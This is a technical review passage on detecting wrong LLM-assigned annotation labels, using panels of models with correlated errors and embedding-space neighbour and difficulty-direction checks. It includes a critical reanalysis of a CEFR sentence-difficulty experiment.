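Kim and colleagues also had 20 LLMs rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, a task closer to annotation. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the gaps between their ratings and the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. Some of this correlation must come from the human ratings, because if a person rates one résumé unusually low, every model will seem to have rated it too high, even if the models share no bias. When a unanimous panel of models disagrees with one rater, the rater may therefore have made a mistake.

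### How many models, and from which developers?

Shared errors limit what a larger panel can add. If ρ is the average correlation between two models' errors, a panel of n models carries about as much independent evidence as

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

models whose errors are unrelated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.391 among nine LLM judges, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 effective votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. About half of the wrong labels on those items came from overusing a single label, "contradiction".

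*SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to judge labels for online shopping, and estimated that together they provided the equivalent of 2.6 independent votes. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families.

| Models in the panel | Effective votes, same family | Effective votes, different families |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
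| 3 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| No limit | 1.9 | 2.9 |

Three models from different families do nearly as well as any number from one family, but they can still share errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimated that a panel of ten judges was equivalent to 3.5 independent ones, and found that shared errors remained when the model family, prompt style or training seed changed.

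Asking one model to play different people adds less variety than using different models. When He and colleagues gave LLMs the personas of their two experts, kappa was about 0.68 to 0.90 between versions of the same model and about 0.48 to 0.64 between different models with the same persona. Models from a single developer can still differ. Yagubyan's two small OpenAI judges agreed on only 76% of the questions.

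Adding different models helps only if they are good enough. Nakamura and colleagues advise dropping any model whose agreement with humans is well below the agreement among humans, because its differing labels may only mean that it can't follow the codebook. Checking this requires a small human-labelled sample. In their tasks, recent medium-sized and large models performed similarly, and open-weight models performed about as well as commercial ones, so a suitable panel need not be expensive.

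*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) shows how much the second model's quality can matter. When the very small Gemma-270M answered exam questions, checking whether Qwen-7B gave the same answers detected Gemma's errors with a ROC-AUC of 0.820. With the much weaker Qwen-0.5B as the checker, the ROC-AUC was 0.614. In all 13 pairings on this exam where the checker was more than five points more accurate than the model it checked, comparing answers detected errors better than measuring how much ten repeated answers varied in meaning. However, a project with access to a much stronger model should probably use it to assign the labels.

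*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) added cross-model disagreement to the variation in a model's own repeated answers. On a set of ambiguous factual questions, this raised ROC-AUC for four of five small models. The largest gain was for Qwen2.5-7B, from 0.645 to 0.750. ROC-AUC fell slightly for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.764 to 0.753.

Small panels of models leave many items tied on impurity. On a two-label task, three models can only agree or split 2–1, so impurity has two possible values, while with 13 models it has seven. One way to break the ties is to use the probability that an open-weight model assigns to each stored label.

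Running more models costs more, but not all of them need to label every item. Suppose two models label 10,000 texts and differ on 1,500, and reviewers can check 500. Three more models can label just the 1,500 contested texts to help decide which 500 to check. This takes 24,500 calls, compared with 50,000 if all five models label everything. However, this method misses mistakes that the first two models share, even if a third would have avoided them.

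If a project can afford only one additional model, a capable one from another developer is the sensible choice. A panel of three to five models ranks items more finely and gives some protection against one model's quirks. Beyond five, the money would probably be better spent on having people check a random sample of the unanimous labels.

### Showing reviewers two conflicting outputs

The models' labels can also change how a person reviews an item. In Yi's work on medical directories, two models from different developers transcribe each field. When their transcriptions differ, a reviewer sees the original image beside both outputs, with the differing characters highlighted, and enters the final text. A second pair of models and another reviewer repeat the work, and a final reviewer settles any differences between the two results. Yi argues that showing two conflicting outputs reduces anchoring,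 the tendency to accept a single suggestion.

The design assumes that the two models make errors independently. If so, with word error rates of 8.7% and 4.4%, both would be wrong on at most about 0.4% of the fields (0.087 × 0.044). Yi checked 60 fields on which the models agreed and found no errors, but that result is compatible with an error rate of up to about 6%. The share of fields accepted automatically was high partly because Yi left out difficult material. The model pairs matched on 75% to 80% of the fields before Yi removed columns with poor agreement, and on 86% to 88% afterwards.

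One mistake that passed every check shows how the method can fail. The surname "Taibout" was hyphenated across a line break, and both models in the first pair read it as "Taitbout". Because they agreed, no reviewer saw it. In the second pair, one model wrote "Taitbout" and the other "Taihout". Showing the reviewer two outputs reduced the question to a choice between two wrong answers, and the reviewer chose "Taitbout", which matched the first pair's result.

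Yi did not compare this display with showing reviewers one output or none. By contrast, He et al. hid all the models' labels from their experts to avoid influencing them. Showing two options may speed up correction, but a project that also measures how often people dispute its labels should collect the human label before showing either option.

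## How can an embedding space expose a doubtful label?

A project can check an item's label without asking more LLMs by comparing it with the labels of similar texts, which sit close together in an embedding space. The label is suspect if it is inconsistent with those of its neighbors.

The usual way to check an unordered label, such as a topic, is to see whether the item's nearest neighbours have the same label. Difficulty levels and other ratings have an order, so one can also check whether the items lie in that order along some direction in the space.

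### Voting among neighbours

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. Scaling every embedding to length 1 turns it into a unit vector. The cosine similarity of two unit vectors x and y is their dot product, x·y, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For each item, one finds the k most similar items and computes

neighbour agreement = (neighbours with the same label as the item) / k.

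Low neighbour agreement makes a label suspect. If an LLM filed "My card was charged twice" under "technical fault" and nine of the ten most similar messages are under "billing", at most one of the ten shares its label, so the neighbour agreement is at most 0.1.

Zhu, Dong and Liu (2021) developed this check in *Detecting Corrupted Labels Without Training a Model to Predict* and tested it on images. They assume "clusterability", which means that an item and its k nearest neighbours nearly always belong to the same true class. A simple vote then flags an item if its label isn't the most common one nearby. Many other methods train a classifier on the doubtful labels and flag the items where its prediction differs from the label. Zhu and colleagues avoid this training because the classifier can memorise the wrong labels.

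A vote only gives a yes or no, and ranking by neighbour agreement can put items in the wrong order. Zhu and colleagues give this example with three possible labels, where only item 2 has a wrong label:

| Item | Its label | Shares of A, B and C nearby | Neighbour agreement | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.60, 0.40, 0 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| 2 | B | 0.60, 0.40, 0 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| 3 | A | 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.59 |

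Item 3 is the most suspect by neighbour agreement, even though its label is the most common one around it. Item 2 is the most suspect by the adjusted score, which divides the agreement by the square root of the sum of the squared label shares. This divisor is smaller when the nearby labels are mixed.

A larger k makes the vote less sensitive to individual labelling errors, but more distant neighbours are less likely to share the item's true class. Suppose there are two labels and 40% of the labels are wrong, independently of one another. If the item and its neighbours all share a true class, the correct label has a majority 54% of the time among six labels (the item's own and five neighbours') and 83% of the time among 21. If all five nearest neighbours share the item's true class in 80% of cases, using 20 neighbours improves the vote's guaranteed accuracy only if all 20 share it in more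 than about 53% of cases. Zhu and colleagues used ten neighbours in their main tests.

The choice of embedding matters more. On a standard set of small photographs, the F1 score for finding human labelling mistakes ranged from 60% to 98%, depending on which network produced the embeddings. The 98% came from a network trained on the correct labels, which people looking for mistakes don't have. A general-purpose network reached 87%.

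### A student model with a few human labels

*Evaluating LLMs without Oracle Feedback* (Chen, Yin and Tsang, 2025) applies a similar idea to LLM labels. The LLM is the teacher, and MiniLM, a small embedding model, is the student. The user first labels 5% of the texts by hand as a seed set.

For every other text, the student finds the most similar seed texts under each label, typically five, and averages their cosine similarities. It then chooses the label with the highest average. The LLM labels the text twice, once on its own and once after seeing the student's choice. If all three labels match, the item is consistent, and otherwise it is inconsistent. The Consistent and Inconsistent (CAI) Ratio is

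CAI Ratio = (consistent items) / (inconsistent items).

The split into consistent and inconsistent items works as a two-value suspicion score. On ten collections of texts, GPT-4o Mini's labels were 67% to 97% accurate on consistent items and 14% to 57% accurate on inconsistent ones. On CLINC, a collection of user requests, about a third of the items were inconsistent, and by a rough calculation they contained nine tenths of the errors. Part of this difference may come from asking the LLM twice, since an item also counts as inconsistent if the LLM changes its answer.

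Some of the published figures are incompatible. For Llama-8B on CLINC, Chen and colleagues report an accuracy of 90.0% on consistent items and 61.0% on inconsistent ones, but 32.5% overall. The overall accuracy has to fall between the other two.

The ratio describes a whole data set, so a reviewer can't use it to decide which labels to check. Chen and colleagues mainly use it to choose between LLMs. For each of four LLMs, the ratio tended to be higher on the collections that the LLM labelled more accurately, with correlations from 0.72 to 0.93. The LLM with the highest ratio was also the most accurate for six of the ten collections. However, Gemini 1.5 Flash had the highest ratio every time, so always using Gemini would have done equally well.

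### Scattered and systematic errors

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* distinguishes random errors, which fall unpredictably across items, from systematic ones, such as an LLM consistently misclassifying certain topics. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) divides errors more finely. In symmetric noise, every label has the same chance of being flipped. In class-conditional noise, the chance depends on the true class, and in instance-dependent noise it also depends on the text.

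A neighbour vote works as long as wrong labels don't form a majority in any neighbourhood. Suppose an LLM labels 1,000 posts as positive or negative and gets 100 wrong. If the errors are scattered at random, the chance that six or more of an item's ten neighbours have wrong labels is about 1 in 7,000. Neighbour agreement will typically be 0.1 for a wrong label and 0.9 for a correct one.

Now suppose the 100 errors are all sarcastic complaints about airlines that the LLM mistook for praise. There are 125 such complaints, close together in the embedding space, and the LLM labelled the other 25 correctly. Wrong labels in this group have a neighbour agreement of about 0.8 and correct ones about 0.2. The check therefore puts the 25 correct labels near the top of the reviewer's list and the 100 wrong ones much further down.

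In *Detecting and Rectifying Noisy Labels*, Dang, Nguyen and Inoue (2025) tested neighbour agreement on deliberately altered labels. They changed 10% of the labels on web search snippets sorted into eight subjects, and took embeddings from BERT, a small language model, after training it on the altered labels. Detection accuracy was 89.2% when they changed labels at random, 90.5% when they followed a fixed rule, such as always replacing one subject with the same wrong one, and 64.0% when they changed the labels of texts that lay close together. Consistent mistakes are therefore easy to find if most similar texts still have the correct label.

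The drop to 64.0% has a different cause from the one in the airline example. Dang and colleagues took the neighbours from a separate sample of 1,000 texts whose labels they hadn't altered, so the neighbours couldn't share the mistakes. The more likely cause is BERT, which was trained on the altered labels and may have moved the affected texts towards the wrong class. With embeddings from Llama-3.1-8B, which had not been trained on the labels, accuracy was 61.9% for random changes and 63.1% for concentrated ones. Using an embedding model that wasn't trained on the labels avoids this problem, but if the neighbours' labels come from the same LLM, they can still share its mistakes.

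LLM errors tend to follow patterns. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data*, describe GPT-4o-mini filing *Islam: A Concise Introduction* under "Middle East" instead of "World". It might well do the same with similar books. They trained classifiers on ten data sets with GPT-4o-mini's errors, and again with the same number of random errors. The LLM's errors did more damage on nine of the ten. On history books, random errors in 32% of the labels lowered accuracy from 83.2% to 82.4%, while the same number of LLM errors lowered it to 66.5%.

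The harm that wrong labels do to a classifier is only indirect evidence of how well neighbour voting can find them, but both depend on whether the errors are scattered or repeated among similar texts. Scattered errors largely cancel out, while repeated ones look like a rule. In *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained BERT to classify relations between words, with about half the training labels wrong. BERT reached 65.1% accuracy with random errors, 41.0% when wrong labels always went to a similar class, and 51.6% with labels from Llama-3-70b. Judging by these accuracies, the LLM's errors were somewhere between scattered and fully systematic.

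Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, found a smaller difference of the same kind. In single runs, replacing 20% of the training labels lowered accuracy by 3.4 percentage points when the replacements were random, and by 7.4 points when each was the option most easily confused with the right one. Khan and Misri attribute the larger drop to the wrong labels being consistent with each other. They had screened their data by having an LLM answer each item a second time without seeing the intended label, and dropped items where the answers differed. Like repeated runs, this misses errors that the LLM makes both times. A model from another family also labelled the test items that had passed the screening, and it disagreed with 3.5% of the existing labels. On questions with several named options, it chose the easily confused option in about half of its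 disagreements.

The earlier results on teachers' messages suggest that a group of LLMs can interpret a category differently from human raters. An embedding check on one LLM's labels will probably miss this, because the labels can be consistent with one another and still differ from what people would choose. Using a small human-labelled set as the neighbours, as Chen and colleagues do, would catch more of these disputes, but labelling that set would use part of the review budget.

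### When similar texts have different labels

Embeddings tend to place texts about the same subject close together, so they help check topic labels but not every other kind of label. In Dang and colleagues' tests with Llama-3.1-8B embeddings, detection accuracy for randomly changed labels was 61.9% on the search snippets but 29.5% on film reviews labelled positive or negative. They attribute the weaker results there to having two classes instead of eight. Another likely reason is that positive and negative reviews of the same film share much of their vocabulary.

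Difficulty labels have the same problem. *How Much Noise Can BERT Handle?* (Khallaf and Sharoff, 2026) warns that topic can mislead language models when they judge difficulty or style. For example, the nearest neighbours of "Volcanoes are very hot" may be technical sentences about volcanoes, most of them correctly labelled C1. A neighbour vote would then flag the simple sentence's A1 label, even though it is correct.

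Khallaf and Sharoff reduced the effect of topic by pairing Wikipedia articles with articles on the same subjects from Vikidia, an encyclopedia for children. They then grouped the sentence embeddings and flagged sentences that seemed to belong to a "noisy" group. With BERT embeddings and the same number of groups for both languages, this flagged 0.8% of the English sentences and 49% of the French ones, so it is hard to treat the flag as a fixed test of label quality.

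We can avoid this problem when the labels form an ordered scale. Two sentences about volcanoes can be close together in most respects and still differ along one direction. If harder sentences generally lie further in that direction, we can compare the sentences' positions along it with their labels.

### Deriving the difficulty direction

Ehara (2025), in *Educational Cone Model in Embedding Vector Spaces*, starts from the assumption that easy texts are less varied than hard ones. Easy texts then lie close together and hard ones spread out, which gives the data the shape of a cone. At its tip is an imagined easiest item, e. If item i is easier than item j, its embedding xᵢ should be closer to e:

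‖xᵢ − e‖ < ‖xⱼ − e‖,

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. The squared distance from xᵢ to e is ‖xᵢ‖² + ‖e‖² − 2e·xᵢ. All embeddings are unit vectors, so the first two terms are the same for i and j and cancel. What remains is e·xᵢ > e·xⱼ, and if w stands for −e, this becomes

w·xᵢ < w·xⱼ.

The number w·x is an item's position along w, the difficulty direction. Harder items should lie further along it. The later steps use only the order of items along w, so the method doesn't test whether easy texts are less varied.

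Nobody knows e, so w has to come from the labels. Every pair of items with different levels gives one constraint: the item with the easier label should have the lower position. The 10,004 sentences that GPT-OSS-120B labelled in Ehara's 2026 experiment give almost 35 million such pairs. No single direction is likely to satisfy all of them, so Ehara adds a slack variable ξ to each constraint:

w·(xᵢ − xⱼ) + ξ = 0, which means ξ = w·xⱼ − w·xᵢ.

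The slack variable ξ is the margin by which the harder item lies ahead of the easier one, and it is negative if the two are in the wrong order. A larger ξ therefore means that the constraint holds better, whereas slack variables often measure how badly a constraint fails.

The best direction is the one with the largest total margin:

maximise Σ ξ, subject to ‖w‖ = 1 and ξ ≥ T for every pair.

w needs a fixed length because doubling w would double every margin. With T = 0, every pair must be in the right order, which no direction can achieve for most real data. Ehara therefore relaxes T to −∞. Pairs may then be in the wrong order, but their negative margins reduce the total.

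This relaxation makes the problem easy to solve. Let D be the sum of the difference vectors over all pairs:

D = Σ (xⱼ − xᵢ), with the harder item first in each difference.

The total margin is w·D. For a vector w of length 1, this equals ‖D‖ times the cosine of the angle between w and D, so it is largest when the two point the same way:

w = D / ‖D‖.

Ehara gets the same result with a Lagrange multiplier λ, the standard way to maximise under a constraint. Setting the derivative of w·D + λ(1 − ‖w‖²) to zero gives D − 2λw = 0, so w is proportional to D. Finding the direction takes only addition and one division, with no training.

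The relaxation maximises the total margin rather than the number of correctly ordered pairs, so a few pairs with very large margins can outweigh many small violations.

In an early test on single words, Ehara took 100 words from the second-easiest category of a vocabulary list and computed a direction for each by comparing it with the easiest words. The directions placed words from the third-easiest category on the harder side every time. A support vector machine, a standard classifier, also scored 100%, so the test was probably too easy to show which method is better.

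Ehara limits the 2026 method to ordered scales that the embedding space at least partly reflects. The difficulty of a mathematics problem, for example, may depend on what a pupil must already know or on the steps in the solution, and an ordinary text embedding may capture neither.

### From a direction to a score for each label

An item's score is the sum of its margins over all its pairs. A low sum means the label fits the direction badly, so the suspicion score is the sum with its sign reversed.

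Ehara's 2026 paper compares two ways to choose w. "Exactw" is meant to be the exact solution derived above. "Most2" sets w to the difference between the mean embeddings of the sentences with the two labels that the LLM assigned most often. This direction runs from the average A2 sentence to the average B2 sentence with GPT-OSS-120B's labels, and from B1 to B2 with Qwen3's. Ehara introduced most2 out of concern that levels with very few sentences could distort the exact direction.

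Six points on a circle are enough to show the calculation. An item at an angle of θ degrees has the embedding (cos θ, sin θ), which has length 1. Three items labeled "easy" are at 10, 20 and 80 degrees, and three labeled "hard" are at 70, 90 and 100 degrees.

The easy embeddings add up to (2.10, 1.50) and the hard ones to (0.17, 2.92). Each item appears in three pairs, so D is three times the difference between these sums (hard minus easy), or about (−5.79, 4.27). Dividing D by its length of 7.19 gives w ≈ (−0.80, 0.59), a direction of about 144 degrees.

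| Angle | Label | Position along w | Sum of margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | easy | −0.69 | 3.67 |
| 20° | easy | −0.55 | 3.26 |
| 80° | easy | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| 70° | hard | 0.28 | 1.65 |
| 90° | hard | 0.59 | 2.58 |
| 100° | hard | 0.72 | 2.97 |

The easy item at 80 degrees has by far the lowest sum. Its margins against the three hard items are −0.16, 0.15 and 0.28. The first is negative because the hard item at 70 degrees lies behind the easy item. That hard item has the second-lowest sum, 1.65. No direction puts all six items in the right order, so the problem with T = 0 has no solution here.

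The doubtful item barely affects the direction of w. Without it, w would point to about 142 degrees instead of 144. In a set of thousands of sentences, one odd label has even less influence, but a large group of similar wrong labels can turn w towards the group, so that those labels appear to fit.

The method can't detect some systematic disagreements, such as when one rater is consistently stricter or more lenient than another. Suppose an LLM uses only the levels from A2 to C1 and always rates a sentence one level higher than the teacher does. The teacher would dispute every label, but lowering them all by one level would leave the same pairs in the same order, so the direction and all the scores would be identical.

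### The printed formula for exactw

Ehara's 2026 paper also writes the exact direction in terms of the mean embeddings of two levels, and this version doesn't generally match the derivation. Let level i be the easier one, with Nᵢ items and mean embedding mᵢ, and level j the harder one, with Nⱼ items and mean mⱼ. Every hard item appears in Nᵢ pairs and every easy item in Nⱼ, so the sum over all pairs is

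D = Nᵢ × (Nⱼmⱼ) − Nⱼ × (Nᵢmᵢ) = NᵢNⱼ(mⱼ − mᵢ).

The direction is the difference between the two means, regardless of how many items each level has. The formula printed in the paper instead gives a direction proportional to Nⱼmⱼ − Nᵢmᵢ, which generally points the same way only if both levels have the same number of items.

The two formulas agree in the example because both levels have three items. Without the hard item at 100 degrees, the pairwise sum gives a direction of 138 degrees, while the printed formula gives 166 degrees.

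The gap can be much larger with real label counts. GPT-OSS-120B assigned A2 to 3,345 sentences and C1 to 29. For these two levels, the printed formula gives 29 times the C1 mean minus 3,345 times the A2 mean, which points almost directly away from the A2 mean and depends very little on the C1 sentences. Any component shared by all the embeddings makes this worse, because it cancels in the difference between two means but not in the printed formula.

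### Why the sum treats levels differently

The second problem lies in the score and would remain with any choice of w. Let pᵢ = w·xᵢ be the position of item i. Its margin is pᵢ − p against every item with an easier label, and p − pᵢ against every item with a harder one, where p is the other item's position. Adding these up gives

score of i = (items labelled easier − items labelled harder) × pᵢ + a constant for its level.

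The constant is the sum of the positions of all items labelled harder, minus the sum for all items labelled easier. The multiplier also depends only on the level, and the label counts in Ehara's experiment are enough to calculate it:

| Level | GPT-OSS-120B: sentences | Multiplier | Qwen3: sentences | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 500 | −9,504 | 635 | −9,369 |
| A2 | 3,345 | −5,659 | 1,626 | −7,108 |
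| B1 | 2,899 | +585 | 4,014 | −1,468 |
| B2 | 3,230 | +6,714 | 3,293 | +5,839 |
| C1 | 29 | +9,973 | 436 | +9,568 |
| C2 | 1 | +10,003 | 0 | – |

With GPT-OSS-120B's labels, a sentence's position affects its score about ten times as much at A2 as at B1, and more than eleven times as much at B2. B1 is in the middle of the scale, so moving a B1 sentence towards the harder items improves its margins against A1 and A2 but worsens its margin against B2 by almost as much. All B1 sentences therefore get nearly the same score, whether they look like A2 or B2 sentences.

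Typical scores also differ by level. Suppose the average positions of the six levels are evenly spaced, one unit apart. The average score is then about 7,600 for B1, 9,950 for A2, 11,100 for B2 and 19,000 for A1, so a typical B1 label is more suspect than a typical label at any other level. An A2 label becomes more suspect than a typical B1 label if its sentence lies about 0.4 units from the A2 average towards B1. A B2 sentence has to lie about 0.5 units from the B2 average towards B1. The top of the list will therefore mostly contain A2 sentences that look hard and B2 sentences that look easy, with the B1 sentences clustered below them.

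Outside the middle of the scale, the score can detect mistakes in only one direction. If GPT-OSS-120B rates a sentence B2 but the sentence's position in the embedding space suggests C1, it scores higher than an average B2 sentence. Its label therefore looks especially safe, even though a teacher who rates the sentence C1 will dispute it. With Qwen3's labels, the multiplier for B1 is negative, so B1 sentences that look hard become more suspect, whereas with GPT-OSS-120B's labels, B1 sentences that look easy do. This reversal comes entirely from how often each LLM used each level.

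Averaging the margins instead of summing them doesn't solve the problem. The multipliers for GPT-OSS-120B become −0.85 for A2, +0.08 for B1 and +0.99 for B2. It might be better to average an item's margins against easier items and against harder items separately, and use the lower average. A B1 sentence would then be suspect if it lay too close to either the easier or the harder items. Ranking the items within each level would also remove the differences between levels, but it would still check each item in only one direction.

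Ehara's 2026 paper does not make clear which formulas produced its results. The method section describes the score as a sum of margins, but a figure caption describes it as an average over all other items. The experiment description refers to differences between the levels' mean embeddings, but according to the results section, exactw averages all the pairwise constraints. Some results are also tagged "chain", which the paper doesn't explain. The tag might mean that only neighbouring levels form pairs.

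Judging by the label counts, exactw was probably not the direction that the derivation calls for, so its results may be weak evidence of how well that direction works. In the full pairwise sum for GPT-OSS-120B, B2 sentences have 92% of the positive weight and A2 sentences have 80% of the negative weight. The sum should therefore be close to most2, which uses only those two levels, but exactw and most2 performed very differently in the experiment. The 29 C1 sentences and the single C2 sentence have only about 1% of the positive weight, too little to cause the distortion that Ehara wanted to avoid. An unweighted comparison of level means would be much more vulnerable, because one C2 sentence would count as much as all 3,345 A2 sentences together.

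## How well did the embedding method find disputed difficulty labels?

The first test on sentences was inconclusive. In the 2025 paper, Ehara embedded the sentences with a small model, multilingual-e5-small, and measured how well the levels assigned by one of the two CEFR-SP teachers fitted the difficulty direction. If the idea is right, the labels should fit worse on sentences where the second teacher chose a different level. The rank correlation between fit and agreement was 0.262, in the expected direction but not statistically significant. A correlation of that size becomes significant at the 5% level with about 57 independent items, so the test probably used fewer, from a corpus of thousands.

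The 2026 experiment is much larger and tests LLM labels. Ehara had GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B-A22B each rate 10,004 sentences, with the CEFR criteria in the prompt. The suspicion scores came from eleven embedding models with 223 million to 738 million parameters, and the baseline was the log-probability of the LLM's own label. Ehara compared each LLM with each teacher separately, which gives four sets of results.

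### The sentences and the two teachers

Arase and colleagues hypothesized that people with enough teaching experience can judge a sentence's level objectively. In a trial on 228 sentences, a graduate student of English education assigned levels that correlated at 0.74 with those of a specialist who had taught for 12 years. For three graduate students from other fields, the correlations were 0.45 to 0.59. To label the corpus, the researchers tested eight people with teaching experience on 100 sentences and kept two, whose correlations with the specialist were 0.75 and 0.73. On average, one differed from the specialist by 0.11 of a level and the other by 0.22.

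The sentences came from school news articles, Wikipedia, and SCoRE, a collection that native speakers wrote for learners of English. Arase and colleagues took sentences of 5 to 30 words that began paragraphs, and left out those with quotations or most kinds of names, so that a reader could understand each one without its context.

Because the two teachers often chose different levels, the corpus counts both levels as correct when they are one step apart. It excludes the 11.6% of sentences on which they were further apart. The remaining 17,676 sentences have 27,841 labels, so the teachers differed on 57.5% of those sentences.

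Ehara doesn't explain where the number 10,004 comes from. It is probably the number of sentences in the corpus without the news articles, which need a separate licence. That part of the corpus has 15,864 labels. If it has 10,004 sentences, the teachers differed on 58.6% of them, close to the figure for the whole corpus.

If so, the test contains none of the sentences that divided the teachers most. A label also can't match both teachers where they chose different levels, so any LLM's dispute rate, averaged over the two teachers, has to be at least 29%.

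### ModernBERT against the label log-probability

The embedding model that did best overall was ModernBERT, an updated version of BERT. These are its results with most2, the direction between the average sentences of the LLM's two most common levels:

| LLM and rater | PR-AUC, most2 | PR-AUC, log-probability | ROC-AUC, most2 | ROC-AUC, log-probability | Precision at 20, most2 | Precision at 20, log-probability |
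|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, Rater A | 0.652 | 0.579 | 0.606 | 0.561 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, Rater B | 0.690 | 0.668 | 0.547 | 0.558 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3, Rater A | 0.591 | 0.539 | 0.593 | 0.567 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3, Rater B | 0.610 | 0.586 | 0.537 | 0.539 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The method had a higher PR-AUC than the probability baselines in all four cases, but a higher ROC-AUC only against Rater A. Against Rater B, log-probability had a slightly higher ROC-AUC, so the claim in Ehara's abstract that the method has a higher AUC than the baselines is only partly true.

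Ehara gives no confidence intervals, but at this sample size the standard error is about 0.006 for each ROC-AUC and about 0.008 for the difference between two unrelated scores. The leads of 0.045 and 0.026 against Rater A are too large to be chance, but the deficits of 0.011 and 0.002 against Rater B could easily be chance. The true intervals will be somewhat wider, because Arase and colleagues deliberately included parallel sentences, such as an original and its simplified version, which aren't independent items.

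Against Rater B, the embedding score had the higher PR-AUC but the log-probability had the higher ROC-AUC, so the embedding score was probably better near the top of the list and the log-probability better further down. That favours the embedding score for a project that can check only a few labels.

Neither score is strong, even at its best. The log-probability reached only 0.54 to 0.57 here, much lower than the 0.74 to 0.77 that Cook and Song found against benchmark labels. This fits the expectation that one person's ratings are harder to predict than a consensus.

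The choice of teacher mattered more than the choice of score. With GPT-OSS-120B's labels and the ModernBERT ranking held fixed, replacing Rater A with Rater B lowered ROC-AUC by 0.059, possibly because the two teachers set the boundaries between levels differently. Rater B may be consistently stricter or more lenient than the LLM, which the embedding score can't detect.

### Estimating the base rate

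It is hard to tell whether a PR-AUC of 0.652 is good because Ehara doesn't report the base rate. But the tables contain some nearly useless rankings, whose PR-AUC should be close to the base rate. The best rows for estimating the base rate are those tagged "p_i exactw", a variant that the paper doesn't explain.

| LLM and rater | ROC-AUC, "p_i exactw" | PR-AUC, "p_i exactw" | Base rate, estimated | most2 PR-AUC minus base rate | Log-probability PR-AUC minus base rate |
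|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, Rater A | 0.509 | 0.528 | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, Rater B | 0.511 | 0.653 | 0.64 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3, Rater A | 0.525 | 0.508 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3, Rater B | 0.501 | 0.558 | 0.56 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

The estimates could be off by two or three percentage points, but they are accurate enough to show that the highest PR-AUC in the experiment, 0.690, is one of the least impressive. Rater B disputed nearly two thirds of GPT-OSS-120B's labels, so a random ranking would score almost as high.

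The LLMs differed from the teachers on half to two thirds of the sentences, and the teachers differed from each other on about 58%. By these estimates, Qwen3 was at least as close to each teacher as the teachers were to one another.

Other studies also suggest that the task is hard. In *A Benchmark Study of Multi-Granular CEFR Level Assessment*, Matsumura and Arase trained 13 models on more than 10,000 English sentences with human CEFR labels. The models' macro-F1 (the average F1 over the six levels) was only 0.49 to 0.59 on new sentences, compared with 0.75 to 0.90 on whole documents, and larger models were not consistently better. Arase and colleagues had reached 0.845 with a specially designed classifier, but they counted a prediction as correct if it matched either teacher's label. Prompting without training does even worse, at least with small models. In *UniversalCEFR*, Imperial, Barayan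 and colleagues (2025) prompted three LLMs with 7 to 12 billion parameters to rate English texts. The LLMs scored 19 to 29 out of 100, while a trained ModernBERT scored 75.8.

Precision at 20 is not very informative when base rates are this high. Twenty random picks from GPT-OSS-120B's labels would contain about 13 that Rater B disputes. Only the largest gap, 18 disputed labels against 11 for Qwen3 and Rater A, would be hard to attribute to chance.

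If the scores of disputed and undisputed labels follow two bell curves of equal width, precision at 500 can be roughly estimated. For GPT-OSS-120B and Rater A, the top 500 would contain about 350 disputed labels with ModernBERT, 315 with the log-probability and 260 with random picks. The same assumption predicts a PR-AUC of 0.61 for ModernBERT, below the actual 0.652, so 350 may be too low.

The embedding score can hardly find disputes in which a teacher assigned C1 or C2 and the LLM assigned a lower level. C1 and C2 make up 13.7% of the teachers' labels in the part of the corpus that Ehara probably used, but GPT-OSS-120B assigned them to only 0.3% of the sentences and Qwen3 to 4.4%. This difference accounts for at least 2,100 of GPT-OSS-120B's roughly 11,600 disputes with the two teachers combined, or nearly a fifth. The LLM presumably labeled most of these sentences B2, and the score can't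 flag a B2 label as too low.

### Choosing among eleven embedding models

ModernBERT was selected as the best model using the same human ratings that measured its performance. If eleven models were equally good and their errors unrelated, the best of them would beat the average by about 0.01 in ROC-AUC through luck. A gap that small can't explain ModernBERT's lead over the log-probability on Rater A's ratings, but it is as large as the differences on Rater B's.

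A project without human labels has no way to know which embedding model will do best on its data, so the median of the eleven is a fairer guide to what it should expect:

| LLM and rater | PR-AUC, median embedding | PR-AUC, log-probability | ROC-AUC, median embedding | ROC-AUC, log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, Rater A | 0.618 | 0.579 | 0.577 | 0.561 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, Rater B | 0.668 | 0.668 | 0.539 | 0.558 |
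| Qwen3, Rater A | 0.538 | 0.539 | 0.543 | 0.567 |
| Qwen3, Rater B | 0.577 | 0.586 | 0.506 | 0.539 |

The median embedding model clearly beats the log-probability in only one of the four cases. The embedding score has the higher PR-AUC in 22 of the 44 combinations of embedding model, LLM and rater, and the higher ROC-AUC in 12. Only ModernBERT and multilingual-e5-large-instruct have the higher PR-AUC in all four cases.

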